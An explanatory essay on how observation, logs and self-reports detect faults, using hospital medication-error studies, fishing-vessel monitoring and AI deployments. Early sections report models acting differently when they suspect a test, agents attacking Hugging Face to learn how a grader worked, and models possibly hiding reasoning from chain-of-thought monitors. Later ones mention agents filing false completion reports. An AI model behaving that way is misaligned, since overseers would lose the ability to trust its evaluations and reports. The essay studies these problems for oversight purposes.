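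The edits did not account for all of the behaviour, and Hobbhahn says the reason is unclear. Removing the visible passage may not remove all of the model's awareness, and the model may also have been weighing several goals.

Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere. One explanation is that the model would behave worse in real use than in tests. Another is that wondering whether a request is a test helps the model recognise misuse, in which case it would recognise misuse in real use too. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour but considered the trend worth watching.

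The same doubt applies to one of OpenAI's most favourable results for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI planted an illegitimate shortcut in some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Astra never tried to use it, whereas its predecessor tried to most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs, and argues that the test was probably easy to recognise. However, any agent attempting a scored puzzle may think about grades without suspecting a safety test. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show.

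Being tested can also make behaviour worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how a test's grader worked, which they would have had no reason to do in ordinary use.

### Through the staff or through the system?

An observer can distort a finding about an AI system in two ways. Staff who use the system may supervise it differently or ask it to do different things, and the system may respond to signs that someone is watching.

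Suppose the hospital's receptionists can check each booking the assistant proposes, and that 4 percent of its proposals are for the wrong site. The receptionists catch every mistake in the proposals they check. With the researcher beside them, they check 60 percent of proposals, so 1.6 percent of patients get a wrong booking. On other days they check 25 percent, and 3 percent of patients get one. The researcher would see wrong bookings at about half the usual rate, even though the assistant behaved the same way throughout.

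The log would show this if it stored the proposals before anyone corrected them, because 4 percent would be wrong on both observed and unobserved days. But the receptionists might also type fuller requests while the researcher watches, which would improve the proposals. To check, the hospital could remove any mention of the observer from the requests and run them through the assistant again. If the requests from observed days still produced better proposals, the receptionists' wording would explain the improvement. If the difference disappeared, the assistant was probably reacting to the mention of the observer.

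Inside an AI company, developers who know that an evaluator will read a session may choose safer tasks for an agent or give it fewer permissions. The agent would then look more cautious than usual without detecting that it was being observed.

### Long stays

Observers can affect people's behaviour less if they stay longer, as the Tanzanian study suggests, but a longer stay also gives people time to identify observers who were meant to be inconspicuous. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, hospital staff said in interviews that nobody recognises student auditors during their first month but that staff then work out who they are. At one site, a nurse would go into an intensive care room to warn colleagues that auditors had arrived.

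An AI system that starts every session afresh cannot get used to an observer it has never detected, however long the observer stays. If the system keeps notes between sessions, those notes may even contain more references to the observer the longer the observer stays.

### Unobtrusive recording

Automatic counters can record what people do when no observer is there. In a Brazilian intensive care unit, human observers recorded staff cleaning their hands on 64.7 percent of the occasions that called for it. According to *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, an electronic system recorded 40.3 percent when no human observer was present. Part of the difference may come from the time of day, because the electronic system also ran at night.

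The study's conclusion that such systems can replace direct observation goes too far if a hospital wants to know why staff skip a step or whether they clean their hands at every important moment. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* points out that human observers, unlike other methods, can monitor all five moments in the World Health Organization's guidelines.

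People also react to devices. Rahe and colleagues gave staff six months to get used to the new dispensers before the first trial observation. By then, nobody could compare the staff's behaviour with how they had acted when using the old ones. Cameras would capture more but would intrude on patients, and secret recording would deny people the chance to refuse.

Silent logging almost entirely avoids changing how an AI system behaves, provided that nothing in the input mentions the logging. But the logs cannot show why a receptionist did or didn't correct a proposal.

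### Tests built from real usage

Developers also need to know how a new model will behave before anyone uses it, so they test it in invented scenarios, which can easily look artificial. Apollo once told OpenAI's o4-mini about a successor, but the model rejected the claim that o4 or o5 existed, so Apollo had to change the setup. Hobbhahn adds that models often get the date wrong and may treat the correct one as a sign of a test. He also worries that attempts to fix evaluation awareness may only make it less visible.

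Some researchers exclude runs in which a model mentions a test. Anthropic did this when choosing its main case studies from one set of simulated deployments, but acknowledged that it was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness of being tested.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more promising approach. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, removes identifying information and deletes the old model's last reply. The new model writes a replacement, responding to what a real person typed, and automated reviewers check that reply for misbehaviour.

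GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all of the traditional tests. These results show that replaying removes most of the obvious cues that a conversation is a test, but they don't prove that the model could not tell real and replayed conversations apart.

The method also predicts behaviour fairly well. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI predicted, without seeing the outcomes, how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Including retrospective predictions for three earlier releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, such a forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

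Agents are harder to replay, because they change files and contact other systems. To replay them, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original files and records of past tool calls, a program used to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones did little better than chance.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. An independent evaluator could use this version to roughly check a company's figures without access to private conversations.

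Replaying old conversations cannot be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still needs to try to provoke rare and dangerous behaviour. Old conversations may also differ from what people ask a more capable model. Some misbehaviour can be detected only in the reasoning trace, and would go unnoticed if a model stopped writing its reasoning clearly.

The invented hospital could replay a month of conversations before installing a new version of its assistant. With 100,000 sessions, it would have a good chance of finding a fault that causes an unrequested cancellation once in 10,000 sessions. But OpenAI's method generates only one new reply per conversation, so the hospital would not see how patients respond to it. The hospital could confirm that the new version displays the correct site for the knee appointment, but not whether the patient reads the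 site name or where she goes on Thursday.

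## Which method finds more when both are applied to the same events?

The hospital could learn what its logs miss by having one person watch patients at the terminal and another read the transcripts of the same sessions, then comparing their lists of faults. No published study appears to have done this with an AI system in ordinary use, but researchers have made similar comparisons for medicines on hospital wards, doctors' use of electronic records and the catch on fishing boats.

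### Watching 2,556 doses

Flynn and colleagues (2002) compared direct observation, chart review and incident reports as ways of finding medication errors in 36 hospitals and nursing homes. In direct observation, as *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* describes it, an observer follows a nurse who is giving out medicines, notes each dose and later compares the notes with the prescriptions. Any dose that the nurse did not give as ordered is an error. In chart review, someone searches the patients' records for signs of errors. Incident reports are accounts that staff file when they notice that something has gone wrong.

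All three methods covered the same 2,556 doses, which contained 457 confirmed errors. The table combines counts from Mulac and Granås (2022), *Detecting Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, with costs from Flynn and colleagues.

| Method | Errors found | Share of the 457 | Cost per dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | 300 | 66% | $4.82 |
| Chart review | 17 | 3.7% | $0.63 |
| Incident reports | 1 | 0.2% | |

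Charts indicated that nurses made one error in every 150 doses, but the true rate was more than one in six. Observing the nurses cost nearly eight times as much per dose as reviewing charts, but it found so many more errors that it cost less per error found, about $41 compared with $95.

Observers still missed a third of the errors, and the way researchers confirm errors can also favour observation. A companion study, *Medication Errors Observed in 36 Health Care Facilities* (Barker, Flynn and colleagues, 2002), counted errors that observers had witnessed and a research pharmacist had verified. If Flynn and colleagues established their 457 errors in a similar way, the total would include few that only a chart could reveal. For example, if a doctor prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to and the nurse gives it as ordered, this kind of observation finds nothing wrong.

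The companion study also helps explain why the charts contained so little. Of the 605 errors it found in 3,216 doses, 43 percent were doses given at the wrong time and 30 percent were omitted doses. A nurse who gives a tablet late may record the scheduled time, and one who misreads a label will record the dose she believes she gave.

Twenty-six facilities declined to take part in the companion study, and the researchers replaced them at random. According to *Medication Errors*, a chapter of an Institute of Medicine report, many of the facilities that gave a reason worried about poor scores and wanted to improve before taking part. The researchers therefore considered their error rate a lower bound. Nurses may also have been more careful than usual while being observed.

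### Which errors do harm?

Most medication errors do not injure anyone. In the companion study, a panel of physicians judged only 7 percent of the errors potentially harmful. Observers are much worse at finding the errors that cause injuries. Mulac and Granås describe a study on four children's wards that identified 33 harmful errors. Record review found 27 of them and incident reports found five, but direct observation and pharmacy logs found none. One likely reason is that an injury may appear hours after the observer has left, and staff then write it in the patient's record.

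*Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods* (Meyer-Massetti, Cheng and colleagues, 2011) compared the results of 28 studies. Observation found the most problems and incident reports the fewest. But incident reports generally had higher specificity, meaning fewer false alarms, and were the most effective method for severe problems, probably because a nurse is more likely to report a patient's collapse than a tablet given an hour late.

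*Differences between methods of detecting medication errors* (Härkänen, Turunen and Vehviläinen-Julkunen, 2020) also found that errors likely to cause harm were more common among those identified by incident reports and by the Global Trigger Tool. Reviewers who use this tool search patients' records for clues, such as an order for an antidote, and investigate any they find. However, *The Severity of Medication Administration Errors Detected Using Three Different Research Methods* lists the Finnish data as 671 incident reports, the records of 463 randomly chosen patients and 1,058 observations. Because these were separate samples, they show what each method tends to find, but not how many of the same errors each would have caught.

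Another review, *Medication-related adverse events in health care*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that voluntary reports mainly contain potential errors and minor harm and leave more serious events undetected. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing the share of reports that concern serious errors with the share of serious errors that are reported. Suppose staff on a ward make 1,000 errors in a month, 20 of them serious, and report ten, five of which are serious. Half of the reports concern serious errors, but 15 of the 20 serious errors go unreported.

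The number of errors staff report also varies widely between hospitals. Mulac and Granås cite a study in which automated surveillance found 3.6 times as many drug injuries as voluntary reports at a university hospital, and 12.3 times as many at a community hospital. In a separate study of hospitalized children, staff reported 93 injuries and the computer found 78. The computer missed every case in which staff had failed to give a drug, because it had no rule for detecting omissions.

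*Detection of medication-related problems in hospital practice* (Manias, 2013) compared seven methods and found too little evidence to prefer any for routine use. *Accuracy, efficiency and efficacy of commonly used medication safety assessment methods* criticises the review by Meyer-Massetti and colleagues for combining very different studies without assessing their quality. Flynn's result is more reliable than the rankings in such reviews because all three methods covered the same doses, but it applies only to errors in giving medicines.

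### Different methods find different events

Jha and colleagues (1998) looked for injuries caused by drugs, including unpreventable side effects. They used three methods for eight months on nine wards of one hospital. Reviewers read patients' charts. A computer program searched the hospital's data for warning signs, such as an order for an antidote, and a trained reviewer checked each alert. Nurses and pharmacists were prompted to report anything they had noticed. The figures below come from Mulac and Granås. A near miss is an error that could have injured a patient but didn't.

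| Method | Injuries found (of 617) | Near misses found (of 86) | Hours of work per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart review | 398 (65%) | 23 | 55 |
| Automated surveillance | 275 (45%) | 2 | 11 |
| Voluntary reports | 23 (4%) | 61 | 5 |

Over eight months, chart review took nearly five hours for each injury it found, and the computer program took less than an hour and a half. Voluntary reports took the fewest hours in total but more than seven for each injury. Their 4 percent share is typical, since AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, estimates that such reports capture 2 to 8 percent of adverse events in hospital.

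The staff reports were still worth keeping because they identified 23 injuries, about 20 of which neither of the other methods had found. Staff also reported most of the near misses, which seldom show up in a patient's laboratory results.

The two more productive methods, chart review and automated surveillance, overlapped surprisingly little. According to *Medication Errors*, only 12 percent of the injuries, or about 74, were found by both. Since each method missed so many injuries that the other found, there were probably more that neither found.

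### Estimating what every method missed

The hospital's two observers marked 16 faulty sessions between them, and the overlap in their marks suggested a total of about 18. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The same reasoning applies to two searches for drug injuries. Chart review found 398 injuries, and the computer had found about 74 of those, or 19 percent. If the computer found 19 percent of all injuries, then its 275 came from a total of almost 1,500. In general, the estimate is the first count times the second, divided by the overlap:

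N ≈ (398 × 275) / 74 ≈ 1,480

On this estimate, all three methods together missed more than 850 injuries. But the calculation assumes that being found by one method doesn't change an injury's chance of being found by another. Mulac and Granås give a reason to doubt this. Automated surveillance depends on numbers and codes, such as abnormal laboratory results, so it would miss a patient whose doctor had written only that morphine was making her drowsy. A person reading the chart would be much more likely to find that case.

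Which method finds more can depend on where the injuries are recorded. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there were 800 injuries. Half show up in laboratory results, where the computer finds 65 percent and chart reviewers find 20 percent. The other half appear only as symptoms in doctors' notes, where the computer finds 5 percent and chart reviewers find 80 percent.

| Where the injury shows | Real injuries | Found by computer | Found by chart review | Found by both |
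|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 400 | 260 | 80 | 52 |
| Doctors' notes | 400 | 20 | 320 | 16 |
| Total | 800 | 280 | 400 | 68 |

The totals are very close to what Jha and colleagues found, yet the formula would give about 1,650 injuries, more than twice the real number. Their data are therefore compatible with a total of 800 as well as 1,500. Applying the formula separately to each kind of injury would give the right answer in this example, but researchers rarely know in advance how to divide the cases.

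Other studies suggest that such specialisation is common. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* compared incident reports with the charts of patients who had died. Problems with diagnosis or assessment made up 0.8 percent of the incident reports and 16 percent of the cases from the charts. Mulac and Granås also cite a study in which computerised surveillance and manual review each found about half of 195 drug injuries, but only 3 percent were found by both. The formula would give an estimated total of about 1,700 injuries, but this estimate reflects the differences between the methods more than the number of patients harmed.

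The estimate can also be too low, as it would be for two observers whose shared training leads them to miss the same faults.

The formula would not work in the invented hospital, where a log reader finds unrequested cancellations and the observer in the entrance hall finds patients who misunderstood their bookings. If no session appears on both lists, the overlap is zero and the formula gives no estimate. The hospital would have to estimate each fault separately.

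### Electronic records and a stopwatch

A nurse's chart contains what the nurse chose to write. Electronic health record systems also keep an audit log, which automatically records who opened which part of the record and when. The audit log is much more like an AI system's log than the chart is.

Researchers have checked software logs against time-and-motion studies, in which an observer follows staff and notes when each activity starts and ends. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared the two for 101 visits to a doctor. The observed and logged times for events such as checking in and logging on typically differed by less than half a minute. The log contained every step that staff carried out in the software, but observers recorded when doctors and their assistants logged in and out for only 71 to 78 percent of visits.

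The audit log did not record when the doctor entered the examination room, because entering doesn't require using the software. Observers recorded that time in more than 90 percent of visits. A clinic that wanted to know how long patients wait for the doctor would need observers, or would have to use the log-in time instead and accept that some doctors talk to the patient before logging in.

Even a complete log needs interpretation. If a doctor clicks on a test result and the log shows no activity for the next two minutes, she may be reading the result or she may have left to take a phone call. Researchers who measure how long doctors actively use electronic health records therefore have to decide how much inactivity to allow. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* found 58 articles that measured active use, but only 34 of them defined it or cited an article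 that did. Some used a five-second threshold set by Epic, a company that sells electronic health record systems. With a limit that short, a doctor who is reading slowly could be counted as inactive.

*Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* notes that these logs can be collected without anyone standing in the clinic, but still calls observation the "gold standard" for checking what they mean. The hospital could also use observers to check its log. If the log showed that patients keep the confirmation on screen for 20 seconds on average, an observer could find out in a day or two how much of that time they spend reading it and how much they spend on other things, such as looking for their glasses.

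### Logbooks, cameras and observers at sea

Fisheries have compared three kinds of evidence that correspond closely to a report, a log and an embedded observer. A fishing logbook is a report despite its name, because the captain writes it. Cameras record the deck continuously, as a log would, and some boats also carry an independent observer.

*Electronic monitoring for improved accountability in western Pacific tuna longline fisheries* (Brown, Desbiens and colleagues, 2021) covers 98 trips by 15 boats in the waters of Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands. These boats fish with long lines of baited hooks, and laying out and hauling in a line once is called a set. The researchers compared the captains' log entries with video of the same sets, which experienced fisheries observers had watched on shore.

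The differences were largest for animals the crew threw back. Captains almost never recorded discarded tuna, billfish or turtles, although the cameras showed them. In Palau, the rate of discarded sharks was 7.7 times higher on video than in the logbooks. For yellowfin tuna, which the boats keep and sell, the video figure was at most 1.3 times higher. In Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, the two records did not differ clearly for discarded sharks. Brown and colleagues suggest that crews there may have kept better records because their fisheries had to meet the criteria for a sustainability certificate, and that captains in Palau also had many more sharks to record.

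The Marshall Islands data also included onboard observers, who did not find more than the cameras. Observers recorded 13 percent less yellowfin than the logbooks, while the cameras recorded 22 percent more. The reason is unclear. People watching video can replay it to identify a fish, but they may also mistake young bigeye tuna for yellowfin. The two figures come mostly from different fishing sets, since only 92 had all three kinds of evidence. Brown and colleagues call for more paired data from cameras and observers to measure the errors of each.

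Logbooks sometimes record more than cameras do. Brown and colleagues cite an Australian tuna fishery in which logbooks tended to include more catches and more encounters with threatened species than the video did. Australian authorities check logbooks against the cameras and impose strict penalties for poor reporting, so captains have good reason to write everything down. Early camera positions and inexperienced video analysts may also have lowered the video counts.

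Installing a camera does not necessarily make reports more honest. Pew's *Electronic Monitoring on Fishing Vessels Improves Self-Reporting* (2019) describes a study in which Australian logbooks became more accurate after boats received cameras. In Palau, however, *Precision of Data from Alternative Fisheries Monitoring Sources* found no significant difference between the logbooks of boats with and without cameras. The likeliest explanation is that Australian captains expected someone to compare their logbooks with the video and punish them for discrepancies, whereas captains in the Palau trial faced no legal consequences for what the cameras showed.

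*Meeting the objectives of fisheries observer programs through electronic monitoring* (Gilman and Zimring, 2018) discusses other weaknesses of human observers, who can be coerced or corrupted and are not placed on boats at random. Both authors work for The Nature Conservancy, the conservation group that ran the Pacific camera trial, so they have some interest in the cameras' success. Still, a lone observer who spends weeks at sea with the crew is clearly easier to pressure than an analyst on shore.

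Eurofish's *Electronic monitoring could be a potent tool* reports that scientists thought combining observers and cameras might be the most reliable method, because observers can examine samples in the most detail and cameras provide continuous coverage. To reduce the work, analysts could watch only randomly chosen parts of the video and compare them with the logbook. An AI company could similarly compare randomly chosen transcripts with the reports its agents write.

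### How much of this applies to AI systems?

In Flynn's study, observers found 300 medication errors and chart reviewers found 17, but this doesn't show that observers find 18 times as many AI faults as logs do. The nurse who made the mistake also wrote the chart, whereas software records a transcript whether or not the AI system detects its mistake. The chart is more like an agent's closing report, which often contains false claims of completion. If the booking assistant cancels the wrong appointment and then writes that everything went well, the report will be wrong in the same way as the nurse's chart, but the transcript will still contain the cancel command.

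Transcripts can also include a model's reasoning trace, whereas hospital charts don't record what a nurse was thinking when she picked up the wrong bottle. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this trace for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. The advantage is smaller if the model leaves incriminating thoughts out of its trace.

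Observers can also see less of an AI agent's work than of a nurse's. On a ward, an observer standing beside the nurse can see the tablets, the patient and the clock. Most of an AI agent's actions take place on servers, so an observer standing beside its user sees only what appears on the screen. Observation should therefore find a smaller share of an AI system's own errors than of a nurse's, except where the system acts in plain view, as a self-driving car does.

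Flynn's observers also had a prescription for every dose, so they knew what should have happened. The hospital's researcher can similarly compare the building a patient names with the one in the booking. An observer watching a developer use a coding agent often has no such standard. It may take days to establish whether a change to a program is correct, and an experienced engineer might still disagree.

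Medication errors were also common, occurring in about one in six doses, so an observer would see several in a single morning. If the hospital's researcher watched 2,556 sessions, the same as the number of doses in Flynn's study, she could expect about 51 patients to leave with a mistaken idea of their booking (one in 50 sessions), but she would have less than a one in four chance of being present for even one unrequested cancellation (one in 10,000 sessions).

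Audit logs and fishing cameras are therefore better guides to what an AI log can do. In those comparisons, the machine's record was at least roughly as complete as the observer's for events it could capture, but it contained nothing about other events, such as a doctor entering a room. How much more an observer finds depends mainly on how many of the important faults the log cannot capture, and studies of medicines or fishing cannot establish this for a booking assistant.

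Some work on AI systems comes close to a direct comparison. In NIST's ARIA pilot, people who had used a chatbot and annotators who read the dialogues gave it different scores, but nobody watched the users. OpenAI's automated reviewer of its internal coding agents reportedly flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, as well as behaviour they had not reported. That is encouraging, but matching employee reports is an easy test. If employees are like the nurses and pharmacists in Jha's study, they notice or report very little of what goes wrong. The comparison would also miss any faults that both the employees and the reviewer missed.

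The hospital could compare the methods properly by having an observer follow 500 patients while log readers worked on the same 500 transcripts, with neither seeing the other's results. Someone else would then use both the notes and the transcripts to decide whether each suspected fault was real. The log readers would need all 500 transcripts, including those with no suspected fault, or the comparison would favour the observer. At a rate of one mistaken patient in 50, there would be about ten such faults, enough to reveal a large difference between the methods but not a small one.

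## What have people on site learned about AI systems in use?

Researchers have studied people using AI systems in clinics, an office shop and software projects. The researchers seldom compared their notes with the system's log, so readers usually have to infer whether someone with only the log could have found the same things.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors do not catch the damage early. Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes but only about 200 retina specialists. Its health ministry aims to screen 60 percent of these patients each year, or about 13,500 per specialist. Google had built a system that checks photographs of the eye for signs of this damage, and its researchers studied how eleven clinics used it.

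Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses at work and interviewed them for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The fieldwork took place in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. In the existing process, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an eye specialist. Most nurses said they were comfortable judging whether a patient had the disease, but their ability to assess the photographs varied.

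Conditions in the clinics affected how well the system worked. Nurses often had to take photographs in rooms that were too bright, and the system rejected poor-quality pictures instead of grading them. A patient with healthy eyes might then still have to see a specialist. The log would contain every rejection, and an engineer who looked at the pictures could probably guess that lighting was a problem. But only someone in the clinic could see whether the nurse had forgotten to close the blinds or had no darker room to use.

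*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Specialists checked every image, and the system was 94.7 percent accurate for sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5 percent), some because of disease and others because of poor eyesight or an ungradable photograph. The ministry could not work out from the accuracy figure alone how many people had to travel to a specialist because of a bad photograph.

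### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often find hard to diagnose. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, developed Sepsis Watch to estimate which emergency patients were likely to develop it. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch* dates the launch to 5 November 2018. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitored the results and passed warnings to doctors.

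*Repairing Innovation*, by Elish and Watkins, describes what the nurses had to do to make the tool work. The study lasted two years, according to PS News (2023), and one of the main problems it documented was that the tool upset the established hierarchy between doctors and nurses. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a nurse practitioner, Dina Sarro, recalls doctors asking why the system had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she says.

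Elish and Watkins call the nurses' response "repair work", the effort of fitting a new system into an organisation whose habits it has disrupted. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how the nurses drew on their knowledge of the medical team's schedules, for example. A log would show when the system raised an alert and when the patient received treatment, but not the phone call in which a nurse persuaded a sceptical doctor.

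Duke's software also tracks treatment, and the Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that compliance with a standard set of sepsis treatments due within three hours doubled after the launch. The fieldwork suggests that another hospital would be mistaken to buy the software without assigning nurses to it, as it might if it knew only this figure. However, the fieldwork cannot show how much of the improvement came from the nurses.

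Elish, the main ethnographer, describes her research as part of an ongoing collaboration with the Duke team (Elish, 2018), and she co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) with the system's developers. Working with them probably gave her better access, but may also have made her more sympathetic to the project.

### The second phase of Claude's shop

The shop Claude ran in Anthropic's office lost money in its first month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the months that followed. Anthropic and its partner, the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, switched to newer versions of Claude and gave the shopkeeper better tools, such as a system for tracking customers and orders. They also installed a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

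Another addition was an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects the business may have started making money despite Cash's management.

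Willison explains in *Project Vend* that the original AI shopkeeper took notes, searched the web, set prices and talked to customers through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software could therefore record almost everything it did. On some mornings, staff discovered that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". They learned this by reading what was in effect a log, which did not require anyone to watch the shop in person.

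Employees contributed knowledge that the agents lacked. One employee asked the shop to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January, and both agents were willing. A colleague then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the manager, and the shopkeeper believed this without evidence. The transcript would contain the claim, but checking it would mean asking the people who had supposedly voted.

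The log was weakest as evidence of what happened at the fridge. An employee reported seeing several people take items without paying. A stock count might have revealed the loss, but not whether customers had stolen the items or someone had miscounted the delivery. The shopkeeper responded to the report by trying to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

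People on site could also help explain why the shop improved. Anthropic credits better instructions and a requirement that the agent check prices and delivery times before answering, but adds that its employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from a change in the customers' behavior. To find people who still wanted to trick the agent, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists run the same test in their newsroom.

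Project Vend is weaker evidence than a planned field study because Anthropic made the model, employed most of the customers and wrote the account. The company also changed several things without clearly separating the phases, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped.

### What sixteen developers believed

The nurses at Duke and the staff around the shop noticed things that a log would not have recorded. But people who work with an AI system every day can be badly wrong about it, as a trial with experienced software developers showed.

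For the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, by a simulated coin flip, to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. On the 136 that allowed AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

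The table shows how much people expected AI to change the time a task took, and what that change would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% | 48 minutes |
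| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

Even after the trial, the developers believed AI had saved them time, when it had made them slower. The slowdown was plausibly anywhere from 2 to 39 percent.

The measured result also came from the developers' own reports of how long they spent on each task. Becker and colleagues checked these reports against recordings of the developers' screens. On the recorded tasks, the slowdown was 25 percent based on the length of the recordings and 24 percent based on the reported times. The developers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. They misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which they had not experienced because they did each task only once.

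An observer beside one developer could not have corrected this mistake. She would have seen him write a request, wait and repair the code, but not how he would have done the same task without the AI. Cursor's log also lacked that comparison. It showed that developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, which could mean that they were wasting time or that they were choosing sensibly. The trial could measure the effect because the coin flip produced two comparable groups of tasks.

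The recordings were more useful for explaining where the time went. Researchers labelled 143 hours of video at a resolution of about ten seconds, and 84 of those hours were usable. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more time writing instructions, waiting for results and reviewing them, and somewhat more with nothing happening on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took about 9 percent of their time, and waiting took about 4 percent.

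Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have kept using it when it didn't help. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for the AI to contribute. The projects were large and old, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. One developer said the AI didn't know that a particular line had to stay for the program to work with older data.

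Unfamiliarity with Cursor does not explain the slowdown, because developers who used a similar editor when working without AI were still 24 percent slower with AI. The trial itself may have altered behaviour, since several developers said that taking part had led them to overuse AI.

Developers could misreport even simple facts about their past experience. The only developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was apparently faster with AI, which suggested that practice helped. After publication, a second developer said he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. He had been slower with AI, and including his tasks reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users from about 25 percent to roughly zero.

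After the trial, 69 percent of the developers continued using Cursor. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have had a good reason to keep using it even if it slowed them down.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

The trial tested tools from early 2025, and AI coding systems have improved a lot since then. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

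This time, the original developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took an estimated 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference, but METR considers the data unreliable mainly because of who took part and what they worked on.

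More developers refused to take part in METR's experiment because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

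Another problem was that some developers now ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long one task had taken. Self-reported times, which had held up well in the first trial, were therefore becoming less dependable.

METR believes that developers probably benefited more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its new estimates are likely too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Like any reanalysis, it could not include the tasks that developers never submitted.

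METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, avoided the problem of participants' reluctance to work without AI by randomly assigning everyone one of two Claude models. All participants had the same task, making a program for training AI models run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared only the two models on one task, so it does not show how either compares with working alone.

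The 2025 slowdown therefore doesn't show how current tools perform. The evidence that self-reports can be wrong is more durable. Skilled people used AI for many hours on work they knew well and still misjudged whether it was saving them time. It is unknown whether people misjudge today's tools by as much.

### Surveys, transcripts and work records

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and distinguished the speed of their work from its value. A researcher might build an interactive chart ten times faster with AI but would not have built it otherwise. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

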